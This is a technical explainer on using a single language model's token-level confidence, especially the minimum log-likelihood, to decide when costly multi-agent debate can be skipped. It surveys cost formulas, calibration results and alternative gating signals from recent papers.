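# Using a single model's confidence to decide when multi-agent debate is unnecessary

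## Single answers, debates and the gate between them

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. In the simplest case, the agents are copies of the same model, each with its own prompt. Debate often produces better answers than a single model does, but it takes several times as much computation and sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Some systems therefore ask one agent first, measure how confident its answer is, and start a debate only if that confidence is low.

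A gate is the rule that decides whether a question needs a debate. It inspects the single-agent answer, which is the answer one model gives before it receives any other agent's output. Ideally the decision would depend on single-agent solvability, meaning whether one agent alone gets the question right. That is unknown until someone checks the answer, so the gate estimates it, usually from the probabilities the model computes as it writes.

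### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The model then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Random drawing is one reason why two copies of a model can answer the same question differently, and a debate among copies needs some such difference.

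A finished answer thus comes with one probability per token. The log-likelihood (or log-probability) of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. If the tokens of a four-token answer have probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.99, their log-likelihoods are about −0.02, −0.05, −0.92 and −0.01. Zero means certainty, and lower values mean less confidence. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which can become too small for a computer to store over several hundred tokens. Adding the log-likelihoods gives the logarithm of that product and avoids the problem.

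A gate needs a single confidence score, and how that score is computed matters. The average probability of these four tokens is 0.83, which looks high. The minimum log-likelihood is −0.92, a probability of about 0.40, and it belongs to the only token the model gave less than an even chance. Some commercial models do not expose their token probabilities, and for those a gate has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

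### Three agents, two rounds

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that much later work copies. In the first round, three agents answer the question independently and give their reasoning. In the second, each agent receives the other two agents' answers and is told to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. Each answer takes one model call, so the debate takes six.

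The final answer usually comes from majority voting, which picks the agents' most common answer. Alternatively, another model can act as a judge, reading the answers and writing a final one. Eo, Moon and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Debate Only When Necessary* and found little difference in accuracy, which favours voting because it avoids the judge's extra model call. Voting can also be used without a debate, by counting the three independent answers from the first round. When those answers are all samples from a single model, this method is also called self-consistency.

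An example in Du and colleagues shows how debate can help an agent correct its answer. The problem asks for the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595. The other muddled its algebra, guessed that there were 40 rubies, and answered 225. A vote at this point would have been tied. After reading both solutions, the second agent corrected the rubies to 140 but put the emeralds at 245, for a total of 560. It needed a further exchange to reach 595.

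Their measurements used an early-2023 version of ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. On a hundred arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and the debate 81.8%. On a hundred grade-school word problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, each give or take about four points, so the debate's lead over the vote on that set could be due to chance.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that the field had settled on a design in which all agents read one another's messages word for word and finish with a vote. They attribute this to convention rather than systematic comparison of the alternatives. Their definition of multi-agent debate excludes a model criticising its own work and feedback that flows only one way. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues used the name "debate" in 2018 for a different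 proposal, in which AI agents argue in front of human judges as a way of checking powerful systems.

### Why the cost grows quickly

When every agent reads every other agent's message, each of n agents reads n − 1 messages per round, for a total of n(n − 1). *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Three agents read 6 messages per round, six read 30 and ten read 90. The total number of messages read grows with the square of the number of agents, while the number of answers written grows only linearly.

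That count assumes that agents see only the latest answers. *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic form of debate in which an agent's next prompt contains the question, its own last answer and the other agents' last answers, so the prompt stays about the same size from round to round. Other systems keep the whole transcript, so each round uses more tokens than the one before.

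Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, work out by how much. Take K agents, R rounds and answers of L tokens each. At the start of round r the transcript holds K(r − 1) answers, or K(r − 1)L tokens, and all K agents have to read it, which makes K²(r − 1)L tokens for that round. Adding up the rounds gives

K² L R(R − 1) / 2.

For three agents, this comes to 9L over two rounds and 90L over five, so two and a half times as many rounds require ten times as much reading. In their own test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, three agents debating for five rounds accumulated about 59,000 tokens, more than the model's context window could hold. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one, so the price rises somewhat less steeply than the token count, but the increase is still large for a problem that one agent can often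 solve alone.

### Two questions at the gate

In 2025, Eo and colleagues built DOWN, which uses the confidence of a single agent's answer to decide whether to start a debate. To their knowledge, it was the first system to do so. DOWN usually measures confidence as the average token probability of the answer. If this score is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise, two more agents answer the question, and the second round of debate proceeds as usual with all three answers.

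Two of their worked examples show both paths. The easy question is whether a hundred thousand lolcats (captioned cat pictures) would fit on a first-generation iPhone. The agent estimated that each picture would take about 100 kilobytes, for a total of 10 gigabytes. It answered yes because the pictures would fit on the 16-gigabyte model, though not on the smaller ones. The confidence score was 0.95, so the gate skipped the debate, and the answer was right after one call. A standard debate also ended at yes but took six calls. Another debate format, in which one agent was assigned to oppose and a moderator decided, started from yes and ended at no.

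The hard question is a long story about three colleagues, George, Amelia and Lily, one of whom must find sponsors while the other two organise an event. The first agent chose Lily, with a score of 0.89, and the gate triggered a debate. A second agent chose Amelia and a third chose George, which is the right answer. After the agents read one another's responses, the first two switched to George, which corrected the group's answer in the vote, but the third switched from George to Amelia.

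A threshold of 0.9, one of the values that Eo and colleagues considered, separates the two questions, whose confidence scores are 0.95 and 0.89. A slightly lower threshold would let both questions skip debate, and a slightly higher one would send both to debate.

A gate's skip rate is the share of questions for which it skips debate. In a system of this kind, a skipped question takes one call and a debated question takes six, so a skip rate of s gives an average of 6 − 5s calls per question. At a skip rate of 80%, the average is two calls.

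The obvious reason to skip a debate is to save computation. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) counts both input and output tokens on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. One agent used 653 tokens per question, while a three-agent debate used 4,034, about six times as many.

The other reason to skip a debate is to protect answers that are already right. In the same experiment, debate corrected a wrong single-agent answer on 11.9% of the questions, made a right one wrong on 6.6%, and left correctness unchanged on the remaining 81.5%. Accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.9%. A perfect gate that held a debate only when it would produce a correction would have reached 88.5%. No real gate can pick out those questions in advance, but skipping some debates can in principle give higher accuracy than always debating.

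Debate sometimes introduces more errors than it corrects. Yoa and colleagues ran three agents for two rounds on MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy fell from 80.0% for the single agent to 74.8% for the debate. But with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on a harder selection of maths problems, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 86.4%. Whether debate helps on average depends a good deal on the model and the task, and its effect also varies from question to question.

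A model can be confident and wrong, and the gate then skips a debate that might have corrected the error.

### Stopping early and pruning

A gate acts before a second agent has produced anything. It differs from early stopping, which ends a debate already under way, and from pruning, which reduces what the agents read during a debate.

A stopping rule can use more information than a gate, because it can take into account whether the agents agree. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) compares several such rules, which stop the debate once a majority agrees, once everyone agrees, or once disagreement falls below a threshold. It measures disagreement as entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents backing answer i. Unanimity gives zero and a two-to-one split gives 0.92. The threshold is H_max(1 − e^(−0.14n)), which rises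 with the number of agents n, and H_max is the entropy of an even spread over all the options. On a four-option question H_max is 2, so the threshold for three agents is 0.69 and a two-to-one split keeps them debating. For seven agents the threshold is 1.25, so they can stop at a five-to-two split, which has an entropy of 0.86.

Bilgin and colleagues note that their rule measures uncertainty across the group, whereas DOWN relies on a single agent's confidence. With three agents, the system must therefore make three calls before it can first apply their rule. According to *From Debate to Decision* (2026), stopping at unanimity is fast, but it commits the system to wrong answers that the agents have persuaded one another to accept.

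Pruning can remove messages, agents or parts of messages. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) describes two established methods. AgentPrune removes redundant messages, and AgentDropout removes redundant agents. Chen and colleagues shorten messages by keeping the passages the model attends to most when it is asked where the other agents disagree with it.

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of which peers each agent reads from the effect of when the debate stops. Each of eight agents read only two peers, so a round took 16 messages instead of the 56 needed if every agent read every other. Fourteen rounds used between 57,000 and 58,000 tokens per question regardless of how the peers were chosen, as expected with a fixed number of messages. With randomly chosen peers, stopping after three rounds cut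 this to about 12,000 tokens, and average accuracy across five benchmarks was 77.3%, compared with 76.9% for all 14 rounds. But stopping at round three lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K from 96.0% to 91.3%.

The three devices can work together, and some systems are hard to classify as just one of them. The design of Chen and colleagues tests each agent's confidence after the opening round, and agents that pass leave while the others continue. Every agent therefore answers at least once. A gate on a single agent's answer can reduce this to one call per question, but the decision then rests on the least evidence because there is no second answer to compare.

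## Minimum log-likelihood: scoring an answer by its least likely token

The minimum log-likelihood of an answer is the log-likelihood of the least likely token in it. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_m,

minimum log-likelihood = min over k of log p(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1}).

The vertical bar means "given". The model computes each probability from the question and everything it has already written, so the score reflects how expected a token was at that point in the text. Most of the problems with this score arise because it doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

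Some papers reverse the sign, so that a higher number means less confidence. SID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, uses a signal called "NLL max", the largest negative log-likelihood in a response. The token with the largest negative log-likelihood is also the one with the smallest log-likelihood, so

minimum log-likelihood = −(NLL max).

Chen and colleagues give two examples. An agent's correct answer to an easy economics question had an NLL max of 1.68, and the agent skipped the debate. Its answer to a harder physics question had an NLL max of 5.51 and went to debate. The least likely tokens in these answers had probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.004. So SID can count an answer as confident even if the model gave one of its tokens less than a one in five chance.

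### Two answers with the same average

A model might assign a fairly high probability to every token in a four-token answer A. In another four-token answer B, such as "It opened in 1937", it might assign very high probabilities to the first three tokens and a low one to the year.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.23 |
| Average probability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
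| Perplexity | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Minimum log-likelihood | −0.22 | −1.47 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood. In answer B the log-likelihoods are −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 and −1.47. Their average is −0.375, so the perplexity is e^0.375, or about 1.45. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

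Unlike the average probability, perplexity distinguishes these answers, but only because they are short. If the same doubtful year appears among 99 other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, perplexity drops to 1.02. A hundred-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.97 has a perplexity of 1.03, so perplexity ranks the answer with the doubtful year as more confident. The minimum log-likelihoods are still far apart, at −1.47 and −0.03. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, all three scores depend only on that token's probability and rank answers identically.

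Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary before it picked a token. The formula is the one given earlier for disagreement among agents, with tokens in place of answers and natural logarithms in place of base 2. If the model picks a token with probability 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty other tokens have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65. The log-likelihood of the chosen token is −0.69 in both cases. LASE, the system of Yoa and colleagues, uses both measures and calls a second agent if the minimum log-likelihood is too low or the highest token entropy is too high.

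### Earlier uses of the score

Using the least likely token to measure uncertainty is an older idea than gated debate. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) cites 2022 work by Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme for it.

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) gives some evidence that low token probabilities can indicate errors. In summaries by Flan-T5 XL, a Google model, the average token probability was about 0.2 at the start of a hallucination (a passage that the source document does not support), compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens. The paper's method therefore flags any token whose probability falls below a threshold while the model is still writing.

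In the same year, *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, a method for deciding when a model should look something up. As *Evolve* (2026) describes it, the model drafts its next sentence, and if any token falls below a confidence threshold, the system uses that sentence as a search query. Checking for any token below the threshold is the same as checking the least likely one, so FLARE is in effect a minimum log-likelihood gate that triggers a search instead of a debate.

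Gupta and colleagues studied model cascades, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the small model's confidence is low. A gated debate has the same structure, with the debate in place of the larger model. The researchers compared the sum and average of the token log-probabilities with several quantiles, including quantile 0, which is the minimum. They argue for looking beyond sums and averages because a model can be rightly confident about articles and grammar, which matter little, but unsure of the one name or number that the question asks for.

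Gupta and colleagues measured average quality over every possible share of questions passed to the larger model, and compared it with passing questions on at random. On the first part of ANLI, a set of difficult inference problems, the minimum did 6.6% better than random selection and the average did 3.6% better. On MNLI, an easier set of inference problems, the minimum did 2.0% worse than random, while the 0.8 quantile did 7.3% better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the minimum did 13.1% worse than random. No single quantile worked on every dataset, so they trained a small network to combine several of them, which was the most consistent method.

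### How well the minimum separates right from wrong

A cascade benefits only if the larger model is right where the small one is wrong, so those figures do not directly show whether the minimum detects errors. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *Lowest Span Confidence* using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a worse score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50%.

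The experiments tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of short-answer questions. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to a reference answer. By this standard, the minimum beat perplexity in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 2 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the minimum reached 73.1% and perplexity only 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. The two exceptions were both on TriviaQA, where perplexity led by less than two points.

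The minimum did badly on TriviaQA in the cascade, but with the newer models it detected errors there well, with an AUROC between 78% and 89%. The cascade's small and large models were both very weak at trivia, and the large model probably also got wrong the questions on which the small model was least confident. Debate can have the same problem, because the other agents can't always fix an error that the gate detects.

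The minimum did much worse on longer texts. RAGTruth contains 899 summaries, answers and descriptions of data, in which human annotators marked the unsupported claims. The minimum scored 42.8% there and perplexity 47.3%, both worse than guessing. On FELM, a set of 847 open-ended responses, the minimum averaged 49.0% and perplexity 57.3%. An agent in a debate usually writes out its reasoning, so its full response is closer to these texts than to a short trivia answer.

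### What lowers the minimum besides doubt

Length is the most obvious cause. Adding a token to an answer can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose each token has an independent 1% chance of having a probability below 0.2. A five-token answer then contains such a token about 5% of the time, and a 300-token answer about 95% of the time, even if the model is equally sure of both. FLARE partly avoids this by scoring one sentence at a time.

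In Gupta and colleagues' French-to-English translations, a gate using the minimum sent long outputs to the larger model more often than short ones. This was partly justified, because the longest outputs often repeated phrases such as "a little bit" in a loop, and a rule based on the true quality of both models' outputs also sent long ones to the larger model more often, though only moderately. Length therefore carries some information about quality, but a gate that uses the minimum cannot separate the effect of length from uncertainty about the answer.

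The minimum can be very low even for correct responses from reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on two sets of difficult questions. On both, its correct responses had an NLL max of around 7.5, which means the least likely token had a probability of about 1 in 1,800. Out of context, that number would look like a sign of serious doubt.

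Wording can also lower the minimum. A model that is certain of a result might start its next sentence with "So", "Thus", "Hence" or "Therefore" and give each a probability of 0.25. Whichever it writes has a log-likelihood of −1.39, nearly as low as the doubtful year's in answer B. Entropy has the same weakness, because it also counts the spread over interchangeable words. Qiao and colleagues add that rare but correct names, and words that the tokenizer splits in an unusual way, can set the minimum for an entire response.

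Formatting can also distort the minimum. In one of the translations, a French name came out as "Lo ?? c" because the model produced an unknown-character token in the middle. Such tokens tend to have low probabilities, and scoring by the minimum picked out translations that contained them. Chat models also produce special tokens that the user never sees, such as markers around a final answer. Chen and colleagues leave certain positions out of their confidence measure because of these special tokens, and to limit the effect of attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of a model's attention regardless of their meaning.

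The minimum also depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it always takes the most likely token, a low probability means that no token was likely. If it samples tokens at random, a low probability can also mean that it drew an unlikely token when another was much more likely. Two sampled runs of the same model on the same question can therefore have different minima even when they reach the same answer.

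Qiao and colleagues propose a compromise between the minimum and the average. Their score averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words, and takes the lowest pair average. In answer B, if each token is one word, the lowest pair is 0.99 and 0.23, which averages 0.61. One odd word counts for less than it does under the minimum, but two doubtful words in a row still produce a low score. On RAGTruth this raised AUROC from 42.8% to 58.7%, which is above chance but still too low to justify using the score alone to decide which long responses to trust.

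### Scoring the answer or the whole response

LASE deals with length and wording by scoring only the tokens of the extracted answer. It prompts the agent to work step by step and put the final answer in a box, as a plain number with no units, currency symbols or thousands separators. The scored part is only a few tokens long and leaves the agent few formatting choices. SID instead takes the maximum negative log-likelihood over the whole response, apart from the positions it excludes.

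A serious drawback of scoring only the answer is that the reasoning has usually settled it before the agent writes it down. In the earlier gem problem, one agent guessed that there were 40 rubies and ended with 225 gems instead of 595. Once the working leads to 225, the model can give that number a probability near 1 in the final answer, even though the guess behind it came several lines earlier, outside the scored part.

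In symbols, the probability that a model gives answer a to question x is

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), summed over every possible line of reasoning r.

The answer-only score depends only on the last factor, computed for the one line of reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose 60% of an agent's attempts contain correct reasoning and end in 595, the other 40% contain the bad guess and end in 225, and in both cases the agent copies the result with a probability of 0.99. The score is then −0.01 on every run, so it doesn't reflect the agent's 40% error rate.

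A score over the whole response includes the token where the agent guessed 40, so it can reflect the doubt, but it also includes several hundred other tokens, any of which could set the minimum for a harmless reason. Neither choice is clearly better, and their scores are on very different scales. SID accepted an answer with a minimum of −1.68. In LASE's tests with GPT-4.1-mini on the competition problems of MATH-500, every answer token had a probability of at least 0.95, a log-likelihood of −0.05, in more than half of the answers.

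When a model answers directly, without written reasoning, this drawback largely disappears. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) scores answers to short factual questions using only the first meaningful token of each answer. The score is one minus the entropy over the model's few most likely candidates for that token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it detected wrong answers as well as, or slightly better than, a method that generates ten extra answers and checks whether they agree in meaning. Gabriel and Wang note that the score is of limited use for long texts and for wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

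### Calibration on MATH-500

A gate with a threshold works as long as accuracy falls as confidence falls, even if calibration is imperfect. Yoa and colleagues assume this relationship in their theoretical argument for LASE, and they tested it on MATH-500. They ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini twice each on the 500 problems and pooled the 2,000 results.

Answers were right 85.5% of the time when their least likely token had a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% of the time when it was below 0.50. The paper labels this measure "Min Logprob", but a log-probability cannot be above zero, so the cut-offs must be ordinary probabilities, equivalent to log-likelihoods of about −0.01 and −0.69. Entropy above 1.0 identified a less accurate group of answers, of which only 30.4% were right. If LASE uses natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.0 corresponds to an even choice among about 2.7 tokens.

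Accuracy rises with confidence, as the gate requires, but 14.5% of the most confident answers were wrong. In the paper's main results, the two models alone averaged 76.5% on the same problems, so the most confident answers were about nine points more accurate than that average. Half of the least confident answers were already right, so a debate could not improve them.

The 2,000 pooled results come from only 500 problems, each counted four times, so they are less informative than results from 2,000 separate problems would be. The two models also differ in accuracy. If the more accurate one also tends to give its answer tokens higher probabilities, part of the trend reflects which model answered, and the score would be less useful in a gate on a single model than the pooled figures suggest.

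### Confidence and the quality of arguments

Two papers by the same team examine log-probabilities inside debates. They study the quality of the arguments rather than whether an answer is right, so they are only indirectly relevant to a gate that decides whether to debate. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), two GPT-4o-mini agents argued about school essays. The Advocate set out an essay's strengths on a given trait, and the Skeptic set out its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini scored each argument from 1 to 3 on each of instruction following, justification and use of evidence, and set the total to zero if it found a critical failure, such as invented evidence.

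The researchers then looked for the summary of the token log-probabilities that best matched these marks. They tried the mean, median, minimum, range and several other statistics, over the whole response and over parts of it. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

For the Skeptic, the best predictor of the total mark was the range of log-probabilities over the first three tokens (highest minus lowest), with a correlation of 0.208 on one set of essays and 0.196 on the other. For the Advocate, the same statistic was the best predictor on one set, at 0.320. On the other set, the median over the whole response was best, at 0.379, and no early-token statistic ranked in the top three. Early-token confidence was therefore the strongest predictor of the total mark in three of the four cases, although the abstract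 calls it "consistently the strongest predictor". The abstract of *The First Tokens Matter*, which appears to describe the same experiment, makes a similar claim.

The minimum over the whole response never ranked among the top three statistics, but the range over the first three tokens is closely related to a minimum. If at least one of those tokens is almost certain, its log-probability is close to zero, and the range is roughly the minimum of the three with its sign reversed. Taken literally, the range's positive correlation with marks then means that arguments with less confident openings got better marks, the opposite of what a confidence gate assumes. The paper may be reporting only the strength of each correlation and not its direction, but designing a gate requires knowing the direction.

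These correlations are modest, and they probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best of many statistics using the same essays they used to measure its performance. The marks also varied little, so there was little to predict. GPT-5-mini gave 93.1% of the arguments the top mark for use of evidence and 76.5% the top mark for following instructions.

*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation with the total mark of 0.350 for the supporting agent, the Advocate, and 0.202 for the critical agent, the Skeptic. The AUROC for detecting critical failures was 80.4% for the Advocate and 63.4% for the Skeptic. These figures match the averages of the two essay sets in the early-token paper, so they are not independent confirmation. The researchers attribute the difference between the agents to the kinds of mistake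 each made. The Advocate tended to exaggerate or invent evidence, which involved unlikely tokens. The Skeptic more often broke procedural rules, for instance by discussing the placeholders that hide names in the essays, which it could do in predictable language.

The paper also tracks confidence across a response. Token probabilities started high, fell sharply within the first 50 tokens, stayed level through the middle and swung widely after about token 550. Fewer responses probably run that long, which may explain part of the late swings. If the pattern holds outside essay marking, the least likely token will often fall near the start or end of a response, regardless of where the doubtful step in the reasoning is.

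### Access to log-probabilities

A gate can use this score only if it has access to the token probabilities. According to Qiao and colleagues, most commercial services keep a model's internal activations private and return at most the log-probabilities of its output. Those log-probabilities are enough to compute the minimum. Exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so a gate that receives only the most likely alternatives must approximate it, as Gabriel and Wang do.

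Yoa and colleagues used log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, and Keramati and colleagues used those from GPT-4o-mini. All three are older commercial models without reasoning. Chen and colleagues used models with downloadable weights, including the reasoning models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.1V-Thinking. They acknowledge that SID's need for internal signals limits its use with closed services. None of these studies computed the minimum for a closed reasoning model.

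If a service hides such a model's chain of thought and returns log-probabilities only for the final reply, the gate can score only the text that follows the reasoning. In that text, a wrong answer can score as high as a right one.

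## Other signals available before a debate

A gate can also use signals other than the probability of the least likely token. The average token probability and the model's stated confidence come from the same single answer. Other signals require more answers, from the same model or a different one. Some gates use a small classifier trained on the wording of the response.

### Average token probability

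DOWN usually averages the token probabilities over the response, which takes no extra calls. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, use only the tokens of the final answer and take the geometric mean of their probabilities, which equals one divided by the perplexity. Like DOWN's average, this score can stay high when one token in a long text has a low probability.

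Models give some answers a high probability whatever the question is. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 without seeing a question, a probability of 0.8 after seeing one indicates little about its confidence on that question. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the answer's log-likelihood under an empty question from its log-likelihood under the real one. For "yes", the difference is ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13. If "no" had a probability of 0.3 without the question and 0.8 with it, the difference would be 0.98. The correction requires a second scoring pass.

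Averages from different models are hard to compare. Lin and Hooi looked at questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, on which GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 disagreed and one was right. Leaving out ties, the right model had the higher raw score in 129 of 212 cases, or 61%. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to answers already known to be right or wrong, raised the share to 263 of 394, or 67%. After one round of debate, the right model had the higher raw score in only 27 of 99 cases, which is a reason to measure confidence before the agents influence one another.

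*Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds each agent's average negative log-likelihood to the debate prompts, so the score affects how agents treat one another's answers but not whether they debate.

### Confidence stated in words

A system can also prompt the model to rate its own confidence. Lin and Hooi have the model add a score from 0 to 100 to its answer, which uses a few extra tokens. Elahi and colleagues ask separately for a rating from 0 to 10 and average three replies.

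Stated confidence is often too high. Fan and colleagues plotted confidence scores for right and wrong answers and found that wrong answers often got high scores, sometimes higher than right ones. Hesitant or shallow responses could also get high scores.

Elahi and colleagues compared stated confidence with the corrected average likelihood on the same questions and the same 14 open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On college-level MMLU questions, the error was 0.42 for stated confidence and 0.28 for likelihood. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stated confidence did better, with an error of 0.17 against 0.40.

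A correction fitted on labelled answers can shrink such gaps without changing which answers rank as most confident. A gate that skips debate for the most confident 80% of questions depends only on that ranking. Elahi and colleagues tested the ranking by discarding the least confident answers step by step and averaging the accuracy of the remaining answers across the steps. If confidence carried no information about correctness, this average would be close to the model's accuracy on all the questions.

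Neither stated confidence nor token likelihood was consistently better. On EZStance, where models classify an author's stance on a topic, stated confidence gave the better ranking for nine of eleven models. On BoolQ each signal was better for five of ten models, and on MMLU token likelihood was better for five of nine. Some differences were large. On BoolQ, Gemma 2-9B scored 0.73 with stated confidence and 0.47 with token likelihood, while Phi-4-Mini scored higher with token likelihood (0.91) than with stated confidence (0.85). The choice therefore has to be tested on the particular model and task.

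Systems that combine different models also need to put the models' stated confidence scores on a common scale. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the debate system ReConcile rescales these scores before it weights the agents' votes. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated scores.

### Disagreement among repeated samples

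Repeated sampling can reveal an error even when the final answer's token probabilities are high. In the earlier gem example, 60% of attempts ended in the right answer and 40% in the same wrong one. Two independent attempts would disagree 48% of the time, which would trigger a debate. They would both be right 36% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so 31% of the answers that passed the gate would still be wrong. If the gate required five attempts to agree, that share would fall to 12%, but all five would agree only 9% of the time.

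Taking several samples uses many tokens. Fan and colleagues measured majority voting over five samples on six sets of questions. On MedQA, the five samples used 3,482 tokens per question, compared with 4,034 for their full debate. On the other five sets, sampling used more tokens than the debate, so a gate that took five samples first would save no tokens there.

A debate can reuse the samples as its opening answers, which offsets some of the extra model calls. With three agents and two rounds, a gate that needs all three opening answers averages 6 − 3s calls at a skip rate of s. At a skip rate of 80%, that is 3.6 calls, compared with 2 for a gate that needs only one answer.

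Repeated sampling fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as can happen when it learned something false in training.

### Agreement between two different models

Two models with different training are less likely to share a mistake. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in the first of its three stages. In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B answer each question independently. If their final answers match, the system returns that answer and stops after two calls.

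If they differ, the two models debate. Each receives the other's reasoning and is told to change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own work. The debate ends when the models agree, when they have swapped answers or held their positions for two rounds in a row, or when it reaches the round limit. On one GSM8K problem about the age of an iPhone, the agents started with 12 and 8 and then swapped answers. The system stopped the debate and moved to the third stage, in which five more agents vote. Two solve the problem from scratch and three review a summary of the debate. They chose 8, the right answer, by four votes to one.

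On MMLU, 80.1% of questions ended at the first stage, and 92.2% of those answers were right. These questions used an average of 980 tokens each. The debate settled another 14.3% of questions with 64.3% accuracy, and the remaining 5.6% went to the vote, which was right 62.2% of the time. Agreement therefore separated easier questions from harder ones, but the agreed answers that were wrong still accounted for about 6% of all questions and nearly half of the system's errors.

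Debating those questions would not have helped much. When Liu and colleagues removed the early stop, token use doubled, but accuracy on MMLU rose only from 86.30% to 86.36%, about one more correct answer out of 1,474 questions. On GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 54.0% to 51.5%, or five questions. If two different models make the same mistake, discussion may just confirm it.

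Accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8% when copies of a single model replaced the two different models. This supports using different models, but the change also affected the later debate, so the result does not isolate the value of the first check.

Elahi and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same gate, in which two models debate only when their first answers differ. They used 30 pairs of models, six for each of five question sets, and had the models exchange reasoning once per debate. They compared the results with the better single model, using weighted F1, a measure related to accuracy. Debating every question lowered the score by 3.3 to 8.2 points on four sets and raised it by 4.4 on MMLU. Debating only after disagreement raised the score by 4.8 points on HatEval, a hate-speech set, and limited the losses on the other three sets to 2.2 points or less, but it reduced the gain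 on MMLU to 3.1 points.

The second model can sometimes help detect errors without writing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through the second model in a single pass and computes the perplexity the second model assigns to those tokens. This perplexity detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty on MMLU, TriviaQA and GSM8K. The method requires a second model that exposes probabilities for input text as well as for text it generates, and it will miss wrong answers to which both models assign high probability.

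### SELENE: agreement and confidence together

*SELENE* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. Several agents answer independently, each giving its reasoning and a confidence from 0 to 1. An encoder converts each agent's question, reasoning and answer into a vector. The first signal, D, is the average of 1 − cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) over all pairs of agents, where Eᵢ is agent i's vector. D is near 0 when the responses are close in meaning.

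The second signal compares each agent's stated confidence cᵢ with the log-likelihood ℓᵢ of its answer:

M = average of |cᵢ − σ(ℓᵢ)|, where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)).

If both D and M are below their thresholds, a single judge model confirms the shared answer. Otherwise, the agents debate. When asked whether penguins can fly, two agents said yes with stated confidence above 0.9 and one said no. D was 0.48 and M was 0.42, which triggered a debate that ended with the right answer.

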